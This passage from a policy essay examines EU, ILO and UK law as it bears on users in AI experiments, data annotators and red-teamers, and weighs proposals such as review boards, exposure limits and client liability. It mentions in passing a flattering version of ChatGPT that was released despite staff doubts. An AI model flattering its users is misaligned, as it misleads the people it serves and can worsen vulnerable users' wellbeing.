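The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) was written with delivery riders and drivers in mind, but it also covers online work. It applies to companies that organize paid work by individuals at a client's request, at least partly through a website or app, and use software to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. Outlier, which recruits freelancers to train AI models, probably fits this description.

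If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A worker hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as one hired directly. Courts must be able to order a platform to hand over confidential evidence, which could help annotators whose non-disclosure agreements keep them from describing their work. But the presumption doesn't automatically apply in social security cases, which is a serious gap for someone who falls ill, because in many countries social security provides sick pay and compensation for work injuries.

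The directive's health rules cover the software that manages workers. If a program flags an annotator for pausing for two minutes, the platform must assess what that pressure does to her mental health. The directive doesn't require the platform to assess the effect of the video that made her pause. A general EU law from 1989 does, because it makes employers assess every risk of a job, but it protects only employees. The new presumption of employment could therefore help annotators most by bringing them under the 1989 law.

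The directive doesn't help a labeler in Nairobi or Medellín, because it covers only work performed in the EU. It doesn't yet help most people in Europe either. Governments had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, judging by Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Until a country passes its own law, a worker there generally can't use the directive against a private company.

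The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labor agency, adopted a treaty on the same subject on June 12, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labor standards for gig work. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* says the treaty covers data work as well as driving and delivery.

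On paper, the final text of the treaty, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), fits annotators better than the directive does. It covers workers whatever their employment status, including those at the end of a chain of subcontractors. Governments must act to prevent any illness or injury arising from the work, which would include harm from the content. Workers may also leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in "imminent and serious danger", without undue consequences. It is unclear whether that would protect an annotator who stops after the fiftieth video of a killing, because psychological harm can build up slowly.

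The treaty binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after two have done so, so it can't be in force before June 2027. A country may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where there are substantial problems. Each government applies the treaty to platforms and intermediaries operating in its own territory. If Kenya ratified it and the United States didn't, Kenya would have to protect labelers in Nairobi but might have no authority over an American client that dealt with them only through a contractor.

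Both measures cover freelance red-teamers who find work through a platform. Salaried red-teamers depend on ordinary employment law, and neither measure covers users.

### The UK's authorized testers

It is a crime in Britain to make or possess indecent images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones. A red-teamer who got an image generator to produce one could therefore be prosecuted, even if she was trying to stop it from happening again. A UK government policy paper argues that without such tests, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail.

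Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defense for testers they authorize, covering child abuse images, extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. In its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government says it could authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Ministers have had this power since June 29, 2026, but testers can't use the defense until ministers make regulations.

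The measure protects red-teamers from prosecution but not from the psychological harm of what they see. If it works as intended, more people will deliberately produce some of the most disturbing material. Ministers may attach conditions to each authorization and fine those who break them, so they could require short sessions and independent counseling. The relevant sections don't require them to do so, but it would be a pity if they didn't, since the state will be deciding who may do this work.

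| Law | Users | Annotators | Red-teamers | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research rules | Only in government-funded research and medical trials | Rarely | Rarely | In force |
| EU AI Act | Participants in tests of high-risk systems | No | No | Testing rules apply; main high-risk duties postponed |
| Platform Work Directive | No | Platform workers in the EU | Platform workers in the EU | Four countries met the deadline |
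| ILO convention | No | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Not in force |
| UK testing power | No | No | From prosecution only | Awaiting regulations |

### The argument for separate rules

The case for a law specifically about learning-time harm can be put as four premises:

1. The harm is distinct in kind.
2. The people who bear it are not the main beneficiaries.
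3. Present law leaves them unprotected.
4. A dedicated rule would help at a tolerable cost.

The first premise depends on why people are exposed to harm. A company that experiments on people wants to learn something, and that aim can conflict with their interests. Research ethics treats this conflict as a reason for special care. Linnet Taylor argues in Issues in Science and Technology that regulators should update the definition of experimentation to include digital and data-driven tests, which people often can't see.

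Learning and ordinary use are no longer easy to separate, as Cursor's five-hour training cycle shows. A rule covering all use that a model learns from would apply to a large share of modern software, while a rule covering only tests with no other purpose would be easy to avoid, since a company could always add another purpose.

Lawmakers could avoid this problem by regulating acts instead of purposes. A company's records can show whether it gave randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot, or updated a model from their reactions. The AI Act already relies on records in a similar way when it distinguishes changes a developer documented beforehand from those it didn't.

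This answer works for users but not for annotators. An annotator and a moderator who watch the same video of a killing could have the same nightmares, so giving only the annotator a shorter shift would be absurd. Annotators need rules based on what they see, whatever the purpose of the work, and those rules should protect moderators too. Red-teamers may have a stronger claim to their own rules because they prompt the model to produce the material themselves, but there is still little evidence that this adds to the harm.

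### Early buyers take risks too

The second premise seems too broad, because it would also support a special law for the first buyers of a new car, which nobody proposes. Those buyers discover faults that the manufacturer fixes for later buyers. Similarly, a surgeon's early patients help her improve for later ones.

Early buyers usually know that the car is new, though. They can wait a year, and they have a warranty. A user in an A/B test often doesn't know they are in one. This matters less if the burden is shared evenly, which depends on how the company picks people. Suppose it runs 1,000 tests a year and each gives a worse version to a random 1% of users. A typical user then gets about ten worse versions a year, and more than nine in ten users get between 5 and 15. If the company instead runs every test in one small country with 1% of its users, everyone there gets all 1,000 worse versions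 and nobody else gets any. Users in that country would have a real grievance, and a rule against always testing on the same people would fix it.

Annotators resemble miners rather than early buyers, since they take risks for a product that mostly benefits other people. Many countries have separate safety laws for mines, so the comparison doesn't rule out special protection for annotators. The mining laws exist because mining has unusual hazards, and they would be needed even if every miner benefited from the coal.

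### Enforcement or new law

A skeptic of the third premise can say that labor and product law already cover most of these harms and need enforcement rather than additions. Some evidence supports that view. A Spanish court has held a contractor responsible for a moderator's mental illness, and a California judge has let moderators' negligence claim against TikTok go forward. Existing law can also be expensive for companies. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, and that Spain is seeking about €450 million from the delivery company Glovo over riders it wrongly treated as freelancers. Meanwhile, 23 of the EU's 27 governments have just missed the deadline for a new law, and they might miss the deadline for another one too.

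For annotators employed in Europe, the skeptic is largely right. The 1989 law already requires their employers to assess the risks of the content. The problem in Barcelona was the small penalty, since inspectors fined Telus only about €20 per worker.

Better enforcement can't help people whom no law covers. Even if enforced perfectly, the AI Act wouldn't let an inspector require consent for a test of a chatbot's personality, and the Platform Work Directive wouldn't protect a labeler in Nairobi. Users in these tests can sue if a product injures them, but they would first have to discover that they were in a test. Simet and Bacciarelli argue that gig workers shouldn't have to win their rights one lawsuit at a time, and the same applies here.

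### The cost of waiting

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because a review that delays bad updates also delays good ones. If Cursor had to wait 30 days for approval, it could miss up to 144 updates while waiting for the first. Delaying a chatbot update could hurt people. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, so every week of review would have left vulnerable users with a model that was worse at detecting them.

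Whether reviewing updates before release prevents more harm than it causes depends on how long the review takes and how likely it is to catch a harmful update. Suppose a company plans ten updates. Nine would each spare 100 people a week from harm, and the tenth would harm 10,000 people before the company withdrew it. If review delays each update by six weeks, 5,400 people come to harm whom the nine good updates would have spared. The review then prevents more harm than it causes only if it has more than a 54% chance of catching the bad update. If each review takes one week, that threshold drops to 9%.

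A fast review could therefore be worthwhile even if it often missed problems, while a slow one would have to be very good. Limiting what gets reviewed also helps. A new button doesn't need approval, and a company should be able to undo a harmful change without asking anyone. The AI Act compromises on speed for high-risk tests. In many cases, a plan counts as approved if the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, which is still slow for a company that updates its model daily.

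Together, the four premises support a fairly narrow law on user experiments that could seriously affect someone's health or livelihood, but not a general law on learning-time harm. Annotators would benefit more from safety rules that cover everyone who has to look at harmful material, and from a way to hold the client responsible.

### Five proposals

Lawmakers, academics and campaigners have proposed several measures that could do parts of this.

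| Proposal | What it requires | Of whom | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Approval before a risky experiment on users | Large online companies | The board has no real power, or companies skip the test and release to everyone |
| Public register | A published entry for each experiment | Large online companies | Important tests disappear among trivial ones |
| Compulsory reports | Notice of serious harm to an authority | Developers, and possibly contractors | Companies that look for harm seem worse than those that don't |
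| Exposure limits | A cap on time or items | Contractors and their clients | Workers lose pay or make up the hours elsewhere |
| Supply-chain liability | Payment for injuries to a contractor's workers | AI companies that buy the work | Clients move the work to places where claims are harder |

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the American law professor Ryan Calo suggested that companies set up internal review boards. The US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, went further with the DETOUR Act. The bill would have required online companies with more than 100 million users to get their users' informed consent to psychological experiments, and to set up independent boards that could block the experiments. The senators introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but none became law.

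One obstacle to having a board review every experiment is the number of them. Several large technology companies each run more than 10,000 online experiments a year, according to a 2017 article by Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke in *Harvard Business Review*. A board that worked 250 days a year would have to decide more than 40 cases a day. If only one experiment in 100 could seriously hurt someone, the board could review only those, about two a week. But someone would have to select them, and the company would have an interest in selecting very few.

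A board also needs the power to veto. The Zurich researchers ignored their ethics committee's recommendations, and OpenAI's managers overruled their staff's doubts about HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT. An outside board with a veto might have stopped both. But reviewing only experiments would give companies a reason not to run them, and OpenAI could have avoided review by releasing HH to everyone at once. The board should therefore review any major change in how a chatbot treats its users, whether or not the company tests it first.

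The DETOUR Act would also have created something close to a *public register* by requiring companies to disclose their experiments to the public at least every 90 days. The EU already has a register of real-world tests of high-risk systems, but the public can't see the entries unless the developer agrees. A public register would let outsiders notice if a company always tested on people in the same country, or if it tested a flattering chatbot for weeks. It would cost little and wouldn't delay anything, but it wouldn't protect anyone directly, and a company could describe a test of a more flattering chatbot as "improving response quality". Entries would be more useful if they had to list what the company measured and how many people took part.

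*Compulsory reports* of harm are already part of the AI Act. A developer that discovers a serious incident during a real-world test, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, must report it and either reduce the risk or stop the test. California's requirement is weaker. As signed, its 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report every year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to a crisis service. Those figures will show how many people seemed at risk, but not whether a particular version of the chatbot made them worse.

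Reporting rules can make companies that look for harm appear worse than companies that don't. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a competitor that never looked could report none. An authority would have to tell companies how to search for harm as well as what to report. No law described here requires a client to report illness among its contractors' annotators. The Platform Work Directive does require platforms to tell the authorities how many people work through them and which intermediaries they use, with updates at least every six months. The worker counts would at least provide the denominator for an injury rate.

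Unions are among the main supporters of *exposure limits*. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, has called for limits on how much distressing material moderators see. The obvious model is radiation protection, where EU law generally caps a worker's dose at 20 millisieverts a year. But distress, unlike radiation, has no unit of measurement, and a single video may do more damage than a hundred insults. A limit on hours would be crude but easy to check.

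Limits can also hurt people paid by the task. Someone who earns 10 cents a passage and reads 200 a day makes $20. A cap of 100 would cut that to $10 unless the rate doubled. She might then read another 100 for a second contractor, which would leave her exposure unchanged. This is realistic, since the labeler Oskarina Fuentes already works for five platforms. A cap would therefore need a guaranteed wage alongside it, and it would work best for employees with only one job.

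*Supply-chain liability* has the widest support. Ngugi reports the Oversight Lab's complaint that the present system leaves workers to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits avoids liability. *AI's Dark Secrets* (Cairo Review of Global Affairs, 2026) also argues that multinationals should be accountable for data workers' well-being. The Platform Work Directive calls for joint and several liability "where appropriate". Under this kind of liability, a worker can claim the full amount from either the contractor or its client. If a court awards her $50,000 and the contractor has only $5,000, the client pays the rest.

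The German government is considering going further by requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, which would effectively ban subcontracting, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The government has no plans to extend the directive beyond platform work, so moderators and labelers at an ordinary outsourcing company might not benefit.

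Liability also gives the client a reason to prevent injuries. Suppose ten annotators fall ill each year, at a cost of $50,000 each, and better sorting software would halve that number for $200,000. A client liable for the illnesses would save $50,000 by buying the software, because it would prevent $250,000 of losses. Without liability, the client would have no financial reason to buy it.

For this to work, the rule should hold the client liable whether or not it supervised anyone. Otherwise, it could share the weakness of the California ruling on TikTok, which may favor clients that ask no questions. The law would also have to cover work done abroad. Since 2017, France has required large companies to plan against serious harm by their subcontractors, including foreign ones. But that law applies only to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, and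 most leading AI developers are American. Without a similar law in the United States, a client that faced claims in one country could send the next contract to another, as Meta did when it moved its African moderation from Kenya to Ghana.
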